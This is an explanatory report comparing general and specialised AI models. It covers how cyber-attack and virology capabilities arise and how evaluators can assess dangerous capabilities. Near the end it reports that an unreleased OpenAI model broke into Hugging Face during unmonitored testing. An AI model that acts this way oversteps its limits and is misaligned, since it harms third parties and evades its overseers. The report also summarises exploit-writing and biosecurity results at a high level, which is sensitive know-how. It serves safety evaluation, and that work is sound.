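The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, starting with a long review of published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. The attack therefore did not depend on a human specialist telling the model what to try.

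The attack on HAWK depended on earlier specialists' published work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics but combines well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. So HAWK was an unsolved problem in a well-documented field, rather than a problem in an unfamiliar one. A model that can quickly absorb a large literature and try many combinations has an obvious advantage in a well-documented field, but would have much less of one in a field with little to read.

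Anthropic does not disclose how much cryptography the model trained on. If the model had trained extensively on attacks against ciphers, the HAWK result would mainly be evidence that domain-specific training works. If it had only its general mathematical training and the papers it looked up, the result would be good evidence that general capability can replace years of specialised study. Anthropic says its models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, but either kind of training could explain such fast progress.

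Anthropic also chose to publish the HAWK result. It describes this and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, as its strongest results, and does not say how many other targets the model failed on. Epoch AI fixed its research problem in advance, which ruled out this kind of selection. The HAWK result was also easier to check, because an attack either recovers the secret key or doesn't, whereas a slightly better training method is easy to confuse with a lucky run. The attack code recovers the key within hours on a weakened version of HAWK.

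The AES work has more in common with the failed research projects. The model first called the problem hopeless and later tried to switch to another cipher. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. It found the main idea within a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on cryptography, and give both the same library of papers. Developers have tried removing data on hazardous subjects from training, but Anthropic has not reported this kind of comparison for HAWK.

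## Will general models overtake specialists in most fields?

General models will probably overtake specialised ones in most fields where the knowledge is public. This will happen more slowly, or perhaps never, where success depends on private judgement, physical measurements or millions of rounds of practice. The best-known forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because some are about training methods and others about how soon AI will match human experts.

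### The main forecasts

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the classic argument for generality, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use more computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. He attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Researchers treat their computing power as fixed during a project, so they build in human knowledge to improve performance. Soon much more computing power is available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes theirs. In chess, for example, programs built around human strategy lost to programs that searched more positions.

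A general method can produce a very narrow model. AlphaZero's self-play works for both chess and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The large lead of chess networks over language models at chess is therefore not evidence against Sutton's bitter lesson, which favors general methods. Language models are harder to reconcile with the lesson because they learn from human writing, and Taskade's *Bitter Lesson Explained* (2026) reports that Sutton now thinks they violate it.

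Eric Drexler expected specialisation to last. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task. Shah (2019) gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples in a summary of the idea. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" replaces "general" because the collection as a whole can do almost anything, even if no single system can. He also expected AI research to become an automated service, which would make new services cheap to build.

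A single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, so Drexler seems to have underestimated how much one system would do. But developers still train separate experts in mathematics and coding before merging them, and general models use specialised tools for some tasks. Much of the specialisation he expected now exists within general models or in the tools they use.

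Thinking Machines, which trained the document-sorting model for Bridgewater, predicts that organisations will tune models to their own work. It argues that an organisation's judgement is not in any public text, so only the organisation can supply it. In the company's study, though, written instructions closed most of the gap between untuned general models and the tuned one. General models also became much better at learning from their own notes in 2026, at least in a board game. An organisation may come to need its own documents and examples more than a model tuned to its work.

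In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest forecast, that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours in 2026. He accepts that models are better at solving problems than at choosing them. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model and can find out by running it.

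In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve great mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers, and later AI itself, to find better learning methods that help in every field. The transformer, the network design behind language models, began as a way to improve translation, and developers first built reasoning models for mathematics and simple code.

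One critic objected that defining what to measure is most of the work. Patel answered that some general measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters a new video game. He also paid for a study of pretraining since 2019, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine learning researchers can do without knowing the subject. This is a good argument for fields with a public literature, but filtering can't recover decisions that nobody wrote down. A system that learns faster would, however, need fewer examples of those decisions.

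Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He sees too little evidence that AI can keep improving itself rapidly with fixed computing power and real-world data, as Patel's scenario requires. Kokotajlo expects that models will quickly stop needing so much data once AI does the research. Erdil's forecasts have also become shorter. Patel's 2025 interview with him began from the view that general AI was three decades away.

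| Forecaster | Transfer between fields | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Not needed, because one method can learn each field separately | Learning from experience replaces built-in human knowledge | Computing keeps getting cheaper |
| Drexler | Little needed | Each service learns its own task | Automated research makes new services cheap |
| Thinking Machines | Doesn't reach private judgement | The organisation provides it | Tuning pays for itself |
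| Patel | New learning methods help everywhere | AI researchers can improve it without field experts | Automated research speeds everything up |
| Erdil | Improvement in AI research may not spread as fast | Real-world data stays scarce | Computing power limits progress |

Matching human experts is also easier than beating specialised AI. The Leela chess network already outplays the median grandmaster, so a general model could equal the best human player and still lose to Leela. If Patel is right about automated research, specialised models should become cheaper to build too, so his forecast could come true even if there are many of them.

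### How long a lead lasts

A simple rule makes these disagreements easier to compare. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a forecasting method. Suppose that training in a field puts a specialised model L points ahead of the best general model, and that general models gain R points a year in that field. If the specialised model stays as it is, then:

years until the lead is gone = L / R

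In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 7-point lead lasts six months. The lead is still substantial, because at the index's original rate of about five points per doubling in task length, it would mean a model could do tasks about 2.6 times as long.

The specialised model's developer can keep improving it too. If it gains S points a year, the lead lasts L / (R − S) years. With S at 7, the 7-point lead lasts a year instead of six months, and if S equals R it never ends. S roughly equals R for a developer who repeats the field training on every new general model, as long as the training adds as much each time. It will probably add less where new general models have already learned the same material.

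The starting model also matters. A specialist built on a general model six months behind the best one starts 7 points down, so field training that adds 7 points only brings it level with the best model. Training raised the accuracy of the database specialist ReViSQL-K2.6 by about ten percentage points, but four of those only closed its gap with the leading general models.

Percentages must be converted to index points before applying the rule. With the index's formula and the hypothetical slope of 0.1 from the earlier example, a rise from 85% to 91.4% equals about 6 points. ReViSQL-K2.6 came out in August 2026, so general models would catch up around January 2027. If the true slope is half as steep, catching up would take twice as long.

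R is close to zero on the parts of a job that depend on private information. Getting better at mathematics doesn't help a model know how a customer splits a lawn-mowing bill, so the specialist's lead lasts until somebody supplies that information. The Bridgewater tasks can test whether a lead depends on private information. If a newer general model with the same instructions beats the tuned one, a better model could infer much of what looked like private judgement.

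### Do past cases fit?

The cases in programming and education fit the rule loosely. OpenAI's specialised system for programming contests lost to the company's next general model, and ELBench found that general models caught up with specialist education models within months. BloombergGPT never had much of a lead, because the stronger GPT-4 came out in the same month. But nobody measured L and R on one scale beforehand in any of these cases, so they support only the weaker claim that leads in well-documented fields tend to be short.

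Med-PaLM 2 lost its lead when Microsoft's researchers found a better way to prompt GPT-4, although GPT-4 itself had not improved. Some of what looks like L may therefore be a lack of effort in testing the general model. In Meher's study of terrorist attacks, an older specialist beat a newer general model, which seems to point the other way. However, that general model, ModernBERT, is far from the best available, and R describes progress among the best.

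Chess shows how much R can vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated about 790 points below the Leela network and about 450 points above an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is some three years older. That suggests general models are gaining about 150 points a year and would need another five years to catch up with Leela. This projection is very rough because the Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo ratings come from different studies. A developer that trained heavily on chess could also close the gap much sooner.

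### How fast fields improve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest comparison of progress between fields. It uses scores on nine existing benchmarks to estimate models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In software, science questions and competition mathematics, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months.

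For computer use (operating websites and ordinary programs), time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but grew about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would need a little under two years to reach the level software had already reached. METR also estimates a lag of about two years.

Later results suggest that the growth continued. According to the news site Claw Times, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that success on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, rose from about 12% to 66%. People scored 72% in the original OSWorld study. If each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, as METR assumes, that rise corresponds to roughly 4.4 doublings. Claw Times says the rise took one year but also dates the two scores to 2024 and 2026, so the horizon probably doubled every three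 to five and a half months.

Early doublings of AI time horizons may have been easier than later ones will be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Computer-use horizons were only a minute or two in early 2025. If Fithian's result also holds for computer use, progress could slow once horizons pass half an hour.

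Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over one year at the software rate. METR's data come from Tesla's driving system, which is itself specialised, so they provide little evidence of how fast general models are learning to drive. But they suggest that physical work can stay hard even for a company that collects enormous amounts of data on it.

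Estimates of R are firmer than estimates of L. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's main software results, which changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, whereas plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20.

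R is also rising, at least for work with clear goals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. If the index rose by 28 points a year, a 7-point lead would last three months.

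Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that AI progress had sped up on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML. On the first three, models with step-by-step reasoning improved two to three times as fast as others. WeirdML gives models unusual machine learning problems, five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

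Work that needs judgement is even harder to track. METR added such tasks to its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. This progress doesn't give a number for R.

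R may also differ between companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models both improved on the general index between the October tests and the November ones that Hong describes. But on Epoch AI's own work, the average for Anthropic's model rose by 17 points while the average for OpenAI's stayed the same, though some of that difference may be luck.

All these rates probably overstate progress in the economy as a whole. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also compares a model with a new employee or freelancer, because the tasks require almost no knowledge of a particular company. METR's software trend therefore can't predict how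 soon a model will replace someone who has worked on the same project for years.

### The best model and the most used one

People often choose a model that isn't the most accurate. A small business may use one general model for everything, even if a specialist would sort its invoices slightly better. A bank that runs millions of database queries may keep a cheaper tuned model even after general models become more accurate. Stanford HAI finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. As accuracy becomes more equal, buyers will probably base more of their decisions on these other factors.

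Usage is also hard to count, because a medical product may run on an unmodified general model, and a general model may pass a chess question to an engine. Many people may use specialised models without knowing it.

The forecasts below cover the next two or three years. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, and those for teaching and management are the least certain.

| Type of field | Public data | Ease of checking | Physical or private knowledge | Cost pressure | Likely best performer | Likely most used |
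|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics | Plentiful | Easy | Little | Moderate | General models | General models |
| Clinical questions | Plentiful | Partly possible | Some, in patients' records | Moderate | General models with good search | Medical products built on general models |
| Teaching and management | Plenty of advice, few records of daily practice | Hard | A lot | Moderate | General models, though often worse than good professionals | General models |
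| Company database queries | Plentiful | Fairly easy | Some, in each company's definitions | High at large volumes | Tuned models now, general models within about a year | Small tuned models at large volumes, general models elsewhere |
| A firm's own routine judgements | Almost none | Only the firm's staff can check | Mostly private | High at large volumes | Tuned models | General models with written instructions, except in large firms |
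| Board games | Unlimited through self-play | Easy | None | High, because speed matters | Specialised models | Specialised models, sometimes through a general one |
| Weather and protein structure | Large, but mostly measurements | Easy once measurements exist | Physical | High | Specialised models | Specialised models, sometimes through a general one |
| Driving and other physical work | Little | Slow and expensive | Physical | High | Specialised models | Specialised models |

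## Do dangerous capabilities come with general capability or need their own training?

General models have become very good at attacking software. Anthropic, which built some of the best of them, says it did not set out to train them for this. General models have also outscored specialists on a written virology test, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear evidence that they can make novices competent in the lab. Developers can keep some biological knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. Doing the same for computer security would be much harder, because so much of that knowledge is ordinary programming.

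### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the general model that later found the attack on HAWK. It limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into software. Breaking in requires finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and then writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Starting from known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

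Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They think the skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, also credits the model's coding and reasoning.

This explanation is plausible, because anyone who understands a program well enough to repair it also knows a lot about how it can fail. But "not explicitly" leaves room for some security material in the training data, and outsiders can't check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. This result confirms that the model has the skill but doesn't show how the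 model acquired it.

### Two models with the same general score

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. That is a stronger claim than the one about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

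| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those programs | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8, though neither model had deliberate cyber training. The most likely reason is that Opus 5 is a much better model in general, with its largest gains in programming, computer use and long office tasks.

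Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally capable overall. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. They are also about equally good at finding security flaws, but Mythos 5 is far better at exploiting them, which suggests that general capability alone doesn't determine cyber skill.

Extra security training could explain this gap, but so could a general weakness of Opus 5 in long projects. Anthropic gave both models 24 hours to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, mostly because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to settle much, and the AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable in long simulated attacks on company networks. The gap may therefore be specific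 to writing exploits.

Although Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 5, the model still had relevant training. It learned from public web text up to May 2026, which presumably includes security manuals and reports of past attacks, and it was trained heavily in programming, the field closest to computer security. The Opus 5 result is therefore evidence of transfer between two closely related fields, and it would be a mistake to expect the same in a field that has little in common with programming.

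Anthropic also tried to hold back cyber skills in Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged that the model was about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, although more capable overall. This suggests that a developer can hold one skill back while others improve. But Opus 5 was far ahead of both by late July, so the effect did not last long.

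### Why cyber scores can jump

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the model's general capability was also above the earlier trend, so general and cyber scores rose faster than expected at the same time.

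On tests of complete exploits, though, the rise looks more like a jump from almost nothing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of 898 known flaws in widely used software within two hours, and Mythos Preview exploited 157.

Steady improvement can produce such a jump when an attack has many steps. One of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks has 32. If a model must succeed at every step without retrying, and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32). At 97% per step, it completes the attack in 38% of attempts. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only seven points, while the chance of completing the attack would rise elevenfold. Real models can retry, so the true effect is probably smaller.

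Finding flaws seems to have improved more gradually. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that people had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models had probably already found most of curl's flaws.

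These results also depend on weak defences. The Institute's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Virology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions with images, of the kind a specialist might face in laboratory work. Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even though the experts answered questions only in their own areas. The experts averaged 22.1%, probably partly because they had to pick out all the correct statements from a list.

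Later models have done better still, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 48.3%, Mythos Preview 57.4% and Opus 5 59%. In July 2026, Anthropic's models ranked on this test roughly as their general scores would predict. As with law or medicine, these results don't separate the effect of general capability from that of field training, because the models were also trained on a great deal of published virology.

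Answering a question correctly is much easier than producing a complete plan. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Average number of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
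| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview on its own | 4.0 |

Every protocol would have failed, and even the best one had two fatal mistakes. The biologists did no better with the model than the model did alone, though the groups were small, with five to twelve protocols each.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to judge how much Mythos Preview would help someone trying to cause serious harm. The typical expert thought it would save meaningful time, but nobody gave it the highest rating, reserved for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Several said it helped most in subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

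Anthropic nevertheless treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, and applies safeguards on that basis. It judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

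### Novices in the laboratory

A person can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still ruin it by contaminating a sample. Laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills, which people learn mostly by practice. A written test can't measure those skills, either in a model or in the person using it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

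Four people with language models completed all three central tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the three tasks. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

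Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success. People with models also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with a model than without one.

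The participants' experience helps explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a more technical task. Over the weeks, people who had a model came to think less of its help, while people without one became more convinced that it would have helped them.

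Participants' own general ability also mattered. Among those with only the internet, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The pattern was similar among those with models, though not statistically significant. The benefit of having a model did not depend on the reasoning score, so there was no sign that models made up for weaker reasoning.

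Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with no background in biology attempted written and programming tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. A model can answer a written question directly, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the procedure.

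The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes in written protocols and may be better at diagnosing what went wrong from a photograph. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that current models would help novices substantially.

### Removing hazardous material from training

If a dangerous capability needs its own training data, a model that never sees that data should lack the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their test questions were proxies for dangerous knowledge and did not ask for anything dangerous.

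The models trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. Most of this gap in knowledge remained after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it recovered it much more easily. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because training a network to suppress what it has learned usually makes the knowledge harder to access without removing it.

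This is the best evidence that general capability doesn't bring a particular body of knowledge with it. But the models were small, and it was unclear whether filtering would work as well on larger ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Even their largest model, though, was tiny by commercial standards.

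O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt or came from a search tool. A more capable model can presumably make better use of the same document. Filtering therefore protects less well against someone who can also find the right papers than against someone who has only the model. Someone with the papers would still have to get any unpublished knowledge and laboratory practice elsewhere.

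Filtering out material on computer security would hurt a developer's business far more than filtering out material on dangerous biological viruses. Few customers would notice if a model lacked knowledge of those viruses, but a model that can't recognise a flaw in a program is bad at programming, which is one of the main things AI companies sell.

### Adding training in a dangerous field

The opposite experiment is to give a model extra training in a dangerous field and measure how much it improves. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and train further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to try to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with security contests.

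Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a stronger general model that OpenAI had already released. o3 was below OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another downloadable model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what downloadable models could do in biology.

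The comparison with o3 suggests that a moderate advantage in general capability can matter more than intensive training in a dangerous field. The training may still have improved gpt-oss a good deal, even though it didn't catch up. o3 also had some training in these fields, including a lot of programming and probably plenty of biology text.

OpenAI had an interest in concluding that the release was safe, but it also has better training methods than almost any attacker, so its attempt was a fairly demanding test. The result applies only to that model. If domain-specific training and general capability are complements, as they were in several of the earlier comparisons, the same training would add more to a stronger model, and downloadable models have improved greatly since August 2025.

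### Models trained on DNA

Some biological risks would not show up in any language model's score. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA instead of ordinary text. It predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next word, and scientists can use it to assess mutations or propose new sequences. It can't answer the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be meaningless for it.

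A model like this gets its ability from domain-specific training, so leaving out the relevant data is an obvious precaution. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model was much worse at predicting their sequences as a result. But as with language models, anyone with the missing data can try training a downloadable model on it.

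Models of this kind are also hard for a novice to use. They produce sequences, but somebody still has to choose a sensible goal, judge the output and do the laboratory work. A general model could help with the first two, so an unchanged specialised model could become more dangerous as general models improve.

General models are also starting to do some of this work themselves. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Without any specialised tool, it did better than a simple use of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. On another task, using unpublished RNA data, it matched the best of 57 human specialists. These are narrow computer tasks, and ESM-2 is several years old, but the results suggest that a general model can replace a specialised one for some basic uses.

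### How much each field depends on its own training

In cybersecurity, dangerous skills seem to come with general capability when that includes strong programming. A leading coding model is likely to be good at finding software flaws, even if it wasn't trained on security tasks. Its skill at exploiting them is harder to predict, since two models with the same general score differed widely in this skill. Avoiding cyber training may delay a model's ability to exploit flaws, but is unlikely to prevent it for long.

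In biology, the answer depends on the task. Models pick up published virology from broad training, but mainly because the publications are in the training text, and developers can remove some of them. Designing new sequences has so far depended more on specialised data, though general models are improving at it. The person still has to supply the practical laboratory skill, and there is only weak evidence that a language model can shorten the practice needed. This last judgement is the most likely to change, because it rests largely on a single trial of old models.

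## How can a dangerous capability be assessed in an unfamiliar field?

Evaluators have tests for cybersecurity and virology, but some other dangerous fields have no agreed test. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, as still at an early stage. It also notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

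The easiest ways to assess a model in an unfamiliar field use its scores from other fields, while more demanding methods give it documents, tools and practice. None of these methods can prove that a model is harmless, but the more help it gets during testing, the stronger the evidence from a poor result that it lacks the dangerous capability.

### Predicting from general capability

Scores on existing benchmarks cost nothing extra. Benchmarks in different categories have a median correlation of 0.68, according to Epoch AI. If a model scores z standard deviations above average on one benchmark, a rough 95% interval for its score on an unrelated one is:

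r · z ± 1.96 · √(1 − r²)

When two scores correlate at r = 0.68, knowing the first leaves 73% of the original spread in the second, because √(1 − 0.68²) is 0.73. The 95% prediction interval for the second score is therefore about ±1.4 standard deviations.

Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above average on the familiar benchmark. The best guess for the unfamiliar field is 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 standard deviations above average, with an interval from about −0.1 to 2.8, so the model could be anywhere from about average to better than 99% of models there. If serious harm became possible at 2 standard deviations in that field, the chance that the model was already past that point would be roughly 19%.

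This is an approximation, because Epoch AI's figure is a median of rank correlations and the formula assumes ordinary correlations between normally distributed scores. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because wide differences in release date inflate the correlations and the benchmarks mostly cover fields that developers care about. Performance in a field that developers have ignored may follow general capability less closely.

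Averaging many benchmarks helps only up to a point. If every test correlates at 0.68 with the target and with every other test, averaging an unlimited number of them still leaves an interval of ±1.1. The Epoch Capabilities Index typically correlates more strongly than this with individual benchmarks, but those benchmarks are among its inputs, and a test in a new field would not be.

The prediction is even less precise for a model more capable than any in the data, because a small error in the slope of a line matters more the further the line extends. To allow for this, the evaluator multiplies the interval by √(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1)), where n is the number of models in the data and z is the new model's distance from average capability in standard deviations. With ten models, and a further allowance for how poorly so few measure the spread, the interval is ±1.9 for a new model of average capability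 and ±2.6 for one 3 standard deviations above average.

Even this extrapolation assumes a linear trend, but a task with many steps can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy while general scores rise only a little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

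### Testing related skills

A test of a neighbouring skill gives a better prediction. Benchmarks in the same category have a median correlation of 0.79. At that correlation, knowing a system's score on one benchmark leaves 61% of the original spread in its predicted score on another, which gives an interval of ±1.2 standard deviations. Three such tests narrow the interval to about ±1.0 if they also correlate at 0.79 with one another.

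To assess manipulation, an evaluator might test whether a model can work out what a stranger believes or change someone's mind about a harmless subject. A good neighbouring test includes whatever makes the dangerous task hard, which similar subject matter doesn't guarantee. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a poor guide to its skill at exploiting them.

Evaluators usually have to write their own tests for dangerous capabilities in an unfamiliar field, and a new test can easily measure the wrong thing. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, sharply changed models' scores. Having different people write several versions of each question would reveal some of this instability before anyone relied on the result.

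### Finding the step that limits the rest

An evaluator can also divide the dangerous task into steps and test each one. Google uses a similar analysis to set the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It traces the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of capabilities the model would need.

Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds at them 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry, it completes the whole task in about 7% of attempts. Perfecting the four easier steps would increase this to only 10%, while improving the hardest step to 50% would increase it to 37%. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort testing the hardest step, and repeat that test whenever a new model comes out.

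An assessment that relies on a limiting step can be wrong if there is a way around that step. A person could do it by hand, a specialised model could supply the missing result, or the model being assessed might find a route that the evaluator never considered. The list of steps is only as reliable as the evaluator's understanding of the field, which is likely to be poor when the field is unfamiliar.

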